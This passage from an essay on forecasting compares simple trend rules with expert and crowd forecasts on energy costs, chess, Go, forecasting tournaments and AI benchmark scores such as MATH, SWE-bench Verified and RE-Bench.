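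An extrapolation came much closer. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used solar costs from 1977 to 2009 and Moore's law to forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The Oxford figure works out to 5 cents. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the forecast was for home solar systems and the Oxford figure is a global average that includes large, cheaper plants.

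The Oxford report argues that the large models failed because their makers built in their own beliefs about what solar and wind could achieve. It also shows that solar capacity repeatedly exceeded the International Energy Agency's scenarios. Those scenarios describe what would happen under stated assumptions, so they can't be judged as forecasts, but policymakers had few alternatives. Solar costs had fallen by about 85% since 2010, and the researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason why experts don't forecast such falls. He told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% drop in ten years.

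*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that costs fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half the level predicted five years earlier. The 2015 experts had apparently given too little weight to a change already under way, as had the AI researchers who brought forward their HLMI date after 2022.

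Experts made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Always assuming faster progress than experts expect therefore won't correct their forecasts.

The Oxford report and Meng and colleagues differ slightly on how well the trends held. The report describes the falls in solar, wind, battery and electrolyser costs since 2010 as in line with their history, while Meng and colleagues found that costs mostly fell faster than projected. The answer depends on how cost is measured, as the report acknowledges, and on how much history the trend is based on. By either account, the simple extrapolations did better than forecasts that assumed the improvement would soon slow.

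### Sorting old forecasts by method

Broader reviews cover more technologies but seldom compare two methods on the same question. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested whether a forecast's accuracy depended on its method or on eight other attributes. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones.

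Expert methods did produce the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. For example, if an expert says in 1990 that a device will exist by 2000 and it appears in 2008, the expert was right about the device but wrong about the date. Surveys about HLMI mostly ask for dates, and the review found experts weaker at predicting those. It gives no reason to shift their dates in either direction, though, because forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

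*New Space Economy's BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a study that is apparently the one behind the article, since it has the same number of attributes. The study used 2,016 documents to establish whether predicted events had occurred. It included only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame clearly enough to check, which would rule out "Robotics will become more important."

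Even when the forecasts are clear, a review like this can't show whether accuracy came from the method or from the subject being forecast, because people tend to use quantitative methods where they have good data. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and couldn't explain why, so the average result may not apply to AI.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to draw lessons from forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Most were too vague to judge or too hard to check, and forecasters rarely gave probabilities. He also had no baseline for most of them. The lack of a baseline also limits *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), in which a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half were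 "good and timely". That is a poor result for a confident list, but nobody can tell whether a better forecast was possible without another method's answers to the same 100 questions.

### Chess

Chess comes closer to an ideal case for trend extrapolation, because its players have long had a numerical measure of strength. Under the Elo system, the difference between two ratings gives the share of points that the stronger player should win:

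expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a point.

Chess programs began playing in rated human tournaments in 1967. The table gives rounded American ratings for four leading programs. For each date, it also gives the trend rule's projection, based on the average yearly gain since 1968, of when programs would reach 2800, the international rating that world champion Garry Kasparov reached in 1990. American ratings tended to be higher than international ones, so the last column gives the projection for 2900.

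| Program | Year | Approximate rating | Projected to reach 2800 | Projected to reach 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack | 1968 | 1500 | – | – |
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | 2000 | 1994 | 1996 |
| Belle | 1983 | 2250 | 1994 | 1996 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2550 | 1993 | 1995 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The projections put this win one to four years too early, and they hardly change between 1978 and 1988. The average gain was about 50 rating points a year, and Katja Grace's 2013 study *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found roughly the same rate over four decades.

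The 1997 match doesn't establish the date more precisely. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 points to 2 in 1996. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 in 1997, which is the average result for a player rated just under 60 points higher, or about one year of progress at the usual rate. Equal players also produce that score quite often in six games, so chess programs may have caught up with the champion a year or two before or after the match.

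Three well-known predictions relied on different evidence.

| Date | Who | Prediction | What it relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world champion within ten years | Early success with programs that solved problems by rules of thumb | About 30 years too early |
| 1968 | David Levy, a chess master | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | His knowledge of chess and of the weak programs of the time | Correct |
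| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil | A computer will beat the world champion by about 1998 (2000 in some accounts) | The rise in programs' ratings | One to three years late |

Simon and Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made one of the field's most famous bad forecasts. Their forecast was harder to make than Kurzweil's successful one, so comparing the two doesn't clearly show that trend extrapolation works better. In 1957 no program had a rating, so nobody could have fitted a trend, and the event was 40 years away. Kurzweil had more than twenty years of ratings and was predicting something only seven years away.

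Levy's forecast is harder to fit into a comparison of trend projection with expert judgement. He was an expert using judgement, and he won a money bet against leading AI researchers by beating Chess 4.7 in 1978. In 1968, a trend extrapolator would have had almost no data beyond a single program's first ratings. Perhaps Levy forecast better than Simon and Newell because he knew how good a strong chess player is, while they knew how quickly their own programs had improved.

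### Go

Go programs had a less reliable measure of strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, but early programs rarely played in human tournaments. David Fotland, who wrote a leading program, warns that the strength data are poor for the years before programs started playing on KGS, an online Go server that ranks its players. Grace's 2013 study estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the usual unit of handicap, roughly equal to one amateur rank.

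In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and projected that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, judged this one year off. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games in October 2015, then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It defeated Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. Yamashita's date was one year early if the Lee Sedol match counts as overtaking the best humans, or two years early if the Ke Jie match does.

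His forecast looks less secure because the best rank achieved by a program on KGS rose more slowly in the years after 2011. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have changed his calculation if he had repeated it in early 2015. A forecaster who repeated the method as new data came in might have ended up with a worse answer when it mattered most. Brundage doubts that any such update would have put the crossing ten years away, but he hadn't calculated the projection for each date.

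Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired magazine that it might take another ten years. People later quoted this as if it were the expert consensus, but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said it would take at most five years. Another researcher, Alex Champandard, recalled a meeting of game AI specialists who generally agreed that a serious effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress. Bowling was right and Coulom's estimate was too long, but two forecasts can't show how well experts would have done as a group.

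Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends partly on how one counts its computing resources. The day before the match with Lee, Brundage compared the hardware behind several programs.

| Program | Ordinary processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | 0 |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 |
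| AlphaGo, version in DeepMind's main comparison | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

AlphaGo's estimated rating rose from about 2200 in its smallest version to well over 3000 in its largest, the difference between an amateur and a professional. The smallest version would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program, and possibly no stronger than Zen's newest release. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people built Facebook's program. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had probably improved on earlier programs with equivalent hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

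He also made his own projection from the relationship between hardware and rating. DeepMind had tested the program at two seconds a move. For the equivalent of five minutes a move, about 150 times as much calculation, he projected a rating of around 3500, close to Lee's. AlphaGo's victory the following week is consistent with that projection but doesn't confirm it, because DeepMind had also improved the program since the test.

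Adjusting for hardware makes AlphaGo less surprising in hindsight, but it would have helped someone projecting KGS ranks in 2014 only if they had foreseen that a large company would put hundreds of graphics processors and a full research team into Go. An analyst who can adjust for hardware, data and staff after the event can make almost any jump fit the earlier trend. Brundage more usefully suggested publishing forecasts for different levels of effort in advance.

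Later results also weaken the idea that AlphaGo's strength came mostly from its hardware. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, had won 100 games to 0 against the version that played Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the earlier version had used 48. Better methods evidently made a large difference, and a trend in ranks might not reflect such methods until someone had invented them.

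### Famous games, clear targets

Chess and Go are only two cases, and people remember them because the machines won. That selection would make them a biased sample even if both projections had been perfect, as it does with surviving benchmarks. They are also not fully independent, because faster computers helped in both games. Grace's 2013 study found the evidence consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in each.

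Chess and Go forecasters also had an unusually clear target, because a match could settle who was stronger. Energy forecasters had a similar advantage, because people can keep measuring costs after the forecast date has passed.

A correct date for such a target may be little help in forecasting anything else. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. The chess ratings available at the time pointed to a champion-level program in the mid-1990s. Someone who accepted both that projection and Hofstadter's view would have been almost exactly right about chess, but would also have forecast general AI for about 1995.

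## Experts and a simple trend rule on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison than the records for energy costs, chess and Go. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts between June and October 2022 and, once the outcomes were known, scored the participants alongside the no-change rule and the trend rule.

The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

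### People against two rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual participants did not beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

The result for medians matters most here, because the date people quote from an expert survey also combines many answers. With only 38 questions, either the trend rule or the medians could have a real advantage that is too small to detect, so the result doesn't establish that the rule was better. Still, the participants had several months and good reasons to try hard, while the rule takes about a minute to apply. Someone who needs a short-term forecast could reasonably start with the rule and depart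 from it only when given a good argument.

Judgement had some value, since the educated members of the public whom the institute also tested scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 3rd percentile and the 50th. But expertise in a subject made little difference. Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters.

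Simple rules have beaten forecasters in other fields too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Foresight, a forecasting magazine, reports that surprisingly few entrants in VN1, a 2024 forecasting competition, beat the no-change rule.

The institute says the two rules did well partly because many tournament questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. When events are unlikely, a rule that predicts no change can beat a forecaster who knows the true odds. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. The forecaster gives each one 3%, and the no-change rule gives each one 0%. There is a 54% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. If one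 event happens, the forecaster does slightly better, scoring 0.048 to the rule's 0.050.

AI benchmarks are different because their scores can rise a lot in a year, so we can't assume the tournament's overall result applies to AI. The institute's summary doesn't compare people with the rules on the AI questions alone. It describes the trend rule only as an algorithm that "simply extrapolated the current trend", without specifying how many years of data the rule used or whether it held the gain in points or the growth factor constant.

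### The AI questions

Participants underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
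|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities each group gave to AI systems doing at least as well as they did, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were far below that, superforecasters more so than experts on all four questions. But the four errors are related, because better language models would raise all four results.

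The no-change rule must have done even worse on the three benchmarks. A record score can't fall, so the rule gives the lowest sensible forecast, and the actual scores were well above what people expected. The rule's good overall result must have come from other questions.

The trend rule's performance is harder to judge. MATH was released in 2021, so a forecaster in the summer of 2022 had little more than a year of scores to extrapolate. The Olympiad question was about a gold medal, and no AI system had yet won a medal, so there was no trend to extend. A forecaster would have had to extrapolate a related series, such as scores on easier mathematics problems, and judge what score corresponded to gold.

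Superforecasters matched the experts overall despite doing worse on AI, so they must have done better on other questions. They were closer on two of the climate questions, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

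Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on all six of these questions, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. The experts were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, whereas earlier experts had been too pessimistic about solar and wind costs. Much of a group's score therefore depends on which subjects the organisers include.

### The Metaculus tournament

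Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a larger set of questions, all about AI, from its AI Progress tournament. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament, which offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasting on those 69 had closed between four months and two years before the outcome.

Across all 69 questions, the combined forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Of the 32 benchmark results, 15 fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, compared with about eight expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Of the outcomes for publications and computing, 15 of 17 and 8 of 10, respectively, were below the median forecast.

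| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on COCO (finding objects in images), January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Best score on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), February 2023 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| New natural language processing papers in the year to January 2022 | 9,581 | 8,066 |
| Largest training run by February 2023, in petaFLOP/s-days | 57,278 | 31,713 |
| Graphics processor performance per dollar, January 2022 (index) | 68.8 | 23.2 |

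(A petaFLOP/s-day is the amount of calculation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second.)

The trend rule would probably have helped with some of the benchmark errors. For June 2021, forecasters expected almost no change in the COCO record, and a new paper beat it about a month after the question closed. They made a similar mistake on PASCAL-Context, a benchmark for labelling each part of an image, where the new record was consistent with progress over the previous several years. Forecasters apparently became more pessimistic during a few quiet months, and their predictions ended up close to those of the no-change rule.

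On the questions about papers, however, forecasters seem to have erred by extrapolating exponential growth, when growth in fact slowed. The SQuAD 2.0 record was the same in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023, so a forecast of no change would have been better than the forecast of steady improvement. The largest relative error on the computing questions came from a jump in the price of graphics processors, probably caused by supply shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Neither extrapolating past prices nor asking a typical AI researcher would have given much warning of it.

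Metaculus grades such forecasts with a log score, for which higher is better:

log score = log₂(probability density given to the outcome / density under an even spread)

A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores 0. Forecasts in the AI tournament averaged 0.70, which corresponds to giving the true value about 1.6 times the density of an even spread. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times that density. The AI questions may have been harder. Many of them also closed unusually long before the outcome, which makes the comparison unfair to the forecasters.

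An even spread is also a much easier baseline to beat than the trend rule. It doesn't use the latest value, so it gives a collapse in a benchmark record the same probability as a small improvement. The forecasters' modest lead over it is therefore not evidence that they would have beaten an extrapolation. Several of the computing questions also have limited relevance to AI, because they were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

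### Five benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest survey for 2025 collected one-year forecasts on some of the benchmarks that developers were trying hardest to improve. Its 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, more than a decade before the date in AI Impacts' latest survey. The respondents were well-informed enthusiasts, so their results may not reflect how well AI researchers in general would have forecast.

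| Benchmark | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. A score of 0 means performance equal to that of a system's starting code, and 1 means performance equal to that of human experts. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The scores in the second column include OpenAI's o3 model where it had a result. Some people answered before o3's results came out in December 2024, when the best scores were still 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.

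The median forecast was closer to the actual score than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. On Cybench, it missed by 20 points, while the no-change rule would have missed by 47. A group of people can therefore forecast AI benchmarks much better than the tournament's results might suggest, at least over one year. But beating the no-change rule is easy when scores are rising this quickly, and the survey did not include a trend rule for comparison.

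The forecast for FrontierMath was off by only 0.7 points because two larger errors nearly cancelled when the survey combined people's answers. The median of the answers given before o3's results was about 30% too low, and the median of the later answers was about 10% too high. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at no more than 18.7%. Using Epoch AI's scores for both, progress over the year was larger than the table shows.

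OSWorld scores are also hard to compare, because the maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of tasks depend on live web pages. The outcome in the table is a corrected figure, originally 66.3%. People's forecasts were too cautious by either figure, but the exact size of their error on this benchmark doesn't mean much.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and some of these explanations support using trends. On Cybench, where the median forecast was furthest from the outcome, some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate from existing scores. Others expected developers to withhold good results because high cybersecurity scores might attract unwelcome attention. On RE-Bench, respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that included the outcome of 1.13, were more likely than others to start from previous rates of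 improvement. Some of the higher forecasts exceeded the test's estimated maximum of about 1.8, which suggests that those respondents hadn't considered the ceiling.

Extrapolation was less helpful on SWE-bench Verified. Several respondents predicted a score near 90%, arguing that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI found their reasoning sensible and was puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. It doubted that faulty tasks were responsible, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. However, OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in tasks that make up about 16% of the benchmark, which makes faulty tasks a more plausible explanation.

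### A trend forecast for the same date

Pimpale and colleagues published trend forecasts in February 2025 for three of the same benchmarks and almost the same date, January 2026. They used two curves. A straight line predicted the Chatbot Arena rating of the best model from its release date, and a logistic curve then converted that rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

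They fitted the constants a, b, c and d to earlier models. They fitted the straight line only to models that were the best of their time, and the logistic curve to every model with both a rating and a score.

The researchers made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, because a model's score depends on the software around it. For the lower forecast, they ran 17 models with a simple set of tools. For the higher one, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had tuned their software to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public software. RE-Bench had no comparable public results, so they made only the lower forecast for it.

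| Benchmark | Trend, simple tools | Trend, best public results | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are record scores, so the forecasts from the best public results are the fairer comparison for the two percentage benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the trend forecast was 6 points too high and the survey median 7 points too high. On Cybench, the trend forecast was 16 points too low and the survey median 20 points too low. The two methods made nearly the same errors, which is more striking than the trend's slight advantage on both benchmarks. Differences of one and four points can't establish which method is more accurate.

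On RE-Bench, people did far better than the trend, missing by 0.03 compared with 0.40. Part of the gap comes from the data, since METR had supplied scores for only eight models and had not tried hard to get the best performance out of them. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too low for this reason. The outcome was also measured on only five of the seven problems, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

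The survey respondents may also have had better information. Many of them knew o3's scores, whereas the newest OpenAI model that Pimpale and colleagues tested was o1. Almost all the models behind the trend dated from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The researchers said this change could make progress faster than they forecast, and progress on Cybench and RE-Bench was faster. Respondents could take o3 into account as soon as they heard about it, but adding one model to a long series changes the fitted curve little.

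The choice of data mattered more than the choice between asking people and extrapolating a trend. The two trend forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, 87% and 54%, are 33 points apart even though they use the same curves and the same date. Once the result was known, someone could make the trend look good by quoting only the 87%, or bad by quoting only the 54%. Pimpale and colleagues published both forecasts in advance and explained how they differ, so readers can compare each one with the right kind of outcome.

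The errors of 6 and 16 points are broadly in line with the backtest, where the method's typical error was 9.5 points. That is a reasonably good sign for the method, because these forecasts were made eleven months ahead and some of the backtest's were made only about two months ahead. The stated uncertainty for RE-Bench was much wider. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI systems to match the expert score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Systems passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date but inside the interval. An interval of almost eight years is reasonable with only eight data points, but it would be little help to someone planning for 2026.

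### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The AI Digest also asked about the effects of AI outside benchmarks, which people found harder to predict. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, almost double.

An outdated starting point explains some of the error. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI thought confusion between annualised revenue and total revenue for the year was unlikely to be the main reason for the error. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year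 total.

Continuing past growth would also have given too low a forecast. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which gives $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion from the updated baseline. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so even the top of this range is 37% below the outcome. A better baseline would have improved both the human and trend forecasts, but no reasonable estimate of the earlier growth rate would have given $30 billion.

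The question about public opinion had the opposite result. Between September and December 2024, 0.38% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that this would reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 0.6%. The forecast was off by 1.4 percentage points, while the no-change rule would have been off by roughly a quarter of a point. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a surge of concern, which didn't happen.

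Three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings also resolved. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill, and a trend rule would have been hard to apply to them because a rating that moves between four levels provides hardly any data.

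Roughly a third of respondents also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They were fairly realistic about their uncertainty on the benchmarks, where the share of ranges that contained the outcome varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, the share was only 58%. Epoch AI suggests that people may have done worse on the wider effects of AI partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. If so, better measurements would help human forecasters as well as trend rules.

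Accuracy on these questions was little guide to who was right about general AI, since people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what they imply. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks in the 2022 tournament.

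The AI Digest has also run a 2026 edition of its survey. If it follows the same format, its questions will resolve after the end of the year. Someone could compare the two methods directly on AI by recording a trend rule's answers to the same questions before then, using only the data available when people forecast.

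## When progress jumps or speeds up

Trend extrapolation helps little when a benchmark is too new to have a history, and it can fail badly when the rate of progress changes. In 2021, forecasters had to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark that was only a few months old. In 2025, the time horizons METR measured grew much faster than their long-run trend.

### A benchmark with one score

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

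| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (robust accuracy) | Classifying images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was still the 6.9% reported when the test came out, so there was no trend over time to extend. Scores did follow a trend with model size, rising very slowly as models got larger. According to a 2023 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, MATH's creators took this to mean that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just bigger models. Anyone who relied on that trend would have expected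 low scores for years.

The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model Google made by training its PaLM model further on scientific papers and on web pages with their mathematical notation intact. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. This voting alone added almost 17 points, because wrong attempts can reach many different answers, which makes the correct answer more likely to be the most common.

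Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the questions resolved. If it had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. When a single paper can raise a record by 43 points, even a forecast with a good central estimate needs a very wide range.

The narrow ranges might be due to the contest's low payouts, which averaged about $20 per question, and to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no such limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached that score four years early. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contest's participants did.

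When a benchmark has too few past scores to project from, forecasters can look at how much scores rose on other benchmarks when those were new. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, but first-year gains on many benchmarks would have given forecasters in 2021 a better idea of how wide to make their ranges.

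Experts made a similar mistake in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to a reader's comment on the report, the set contained only 15 problems, so the experts had expected AI systems to take until 2030 to go from solving about two problems to five.

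### Listing possible improvements

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the MATH record for June 2023. A straight line through the two scores he had by then rises 2.9 points a month and reaches 85.1%. Scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the line's pace, which gave 71%.

He also estimated how much further Minerva's approach could go. The group listed specific improvements and the number of points each might add:

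- a better way to choose among the model's answers than voting: easily 8 points, and up to 25
- more training on mathematics: about 5 points
- better chain-of-thought prompting: 3 to 5 points, and up to 10
- a base model trained on a better balance of size and data: about 4 points
- a larger model: perhaps 2 points

Not all of these would happen, and their effects might overlap, so he didn't simply add them up. His central estimate was a gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried, which again gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then raised his forecast a little, because he had underestimated progress before and because the Metaculus median was 74%.

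The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 50.3% | 19.3 points too low |
| Hypermind median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 5.5 points too low |
| Straight line at 60% of the earlier pace | 71% | 1.4 points too high |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 3.4 points too high |
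| Straight line at the full pace | 85.1% | 15.5 points too high |

The result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. Both mechanical rules did badly. His forecast was better mostly because he assumed that progress would slow down. He based that assumption on other benchmarks, because MATH had only two scores, too few to show a slowdown.

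MMLU had a longer history, and the list of improvements made less difference there. Steinhardt estimated that scores had risen by about 1.2 points a month. A year at that pace from the record of 67.5% gives 81.9%, and his median forecast was 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, the 66th percentile of his forecast.

Forecasters still had to choose which pace to project, though. The record had risen by 0.8 points a month over the 14 months to December 2021, then by 2.5 points a month over the next three. Projecting those rates for a year gives 77% and 97.5% respectively, and a forecaster could have defended either as following the trend.

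Steinhardt later checked his reasons as well as his numbers. He attributed about 8 points of the gain on MATH to training on step-by-step solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to better-balanced training and 2 to more data. His list had included most of these, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also get more data. He also hadn't considered that a new model might be worse in some respect, and the GPT-4 version had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva. A list like this can give a sensible range even when some of its items are wrong.

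### Formal and informal expert forecasts

In 2023 Steinhardt compared the groups that had forecast AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He ranked Metaculus's combined forecast first, slightly ahead of his own. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came next, then its superforecasters. Hypermind came last, even though its forecasters had an extra month of information.

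The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. The experts also did better than the superforecasters on both benchmarks in the final results, but two related benchmarks are very little evidence for a ranking.

The experts' good result surprised Steinhardt, who had thought a year earlier that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than the forecasters on Hypermind did. He suggested that effort explained part of the difference. His 2022 impression came from informal hallway conversations, while experts in the tournament gave numerical forecasts and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

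If he is right about effort, how organisers ask experts can affect accuracy as much as whom they ask. AI Impacts' surveys fall between a hallway conversation and a tournament. AI Impacts asks for numbers but pays respondents the same whether or not their answers turn out to be right.

### The seven-month trend

METR had much more history to work with when it introduced the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and tested 13 AI models released since 2019 on 170 of them. For each model, they fitted a curve of this form:

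chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

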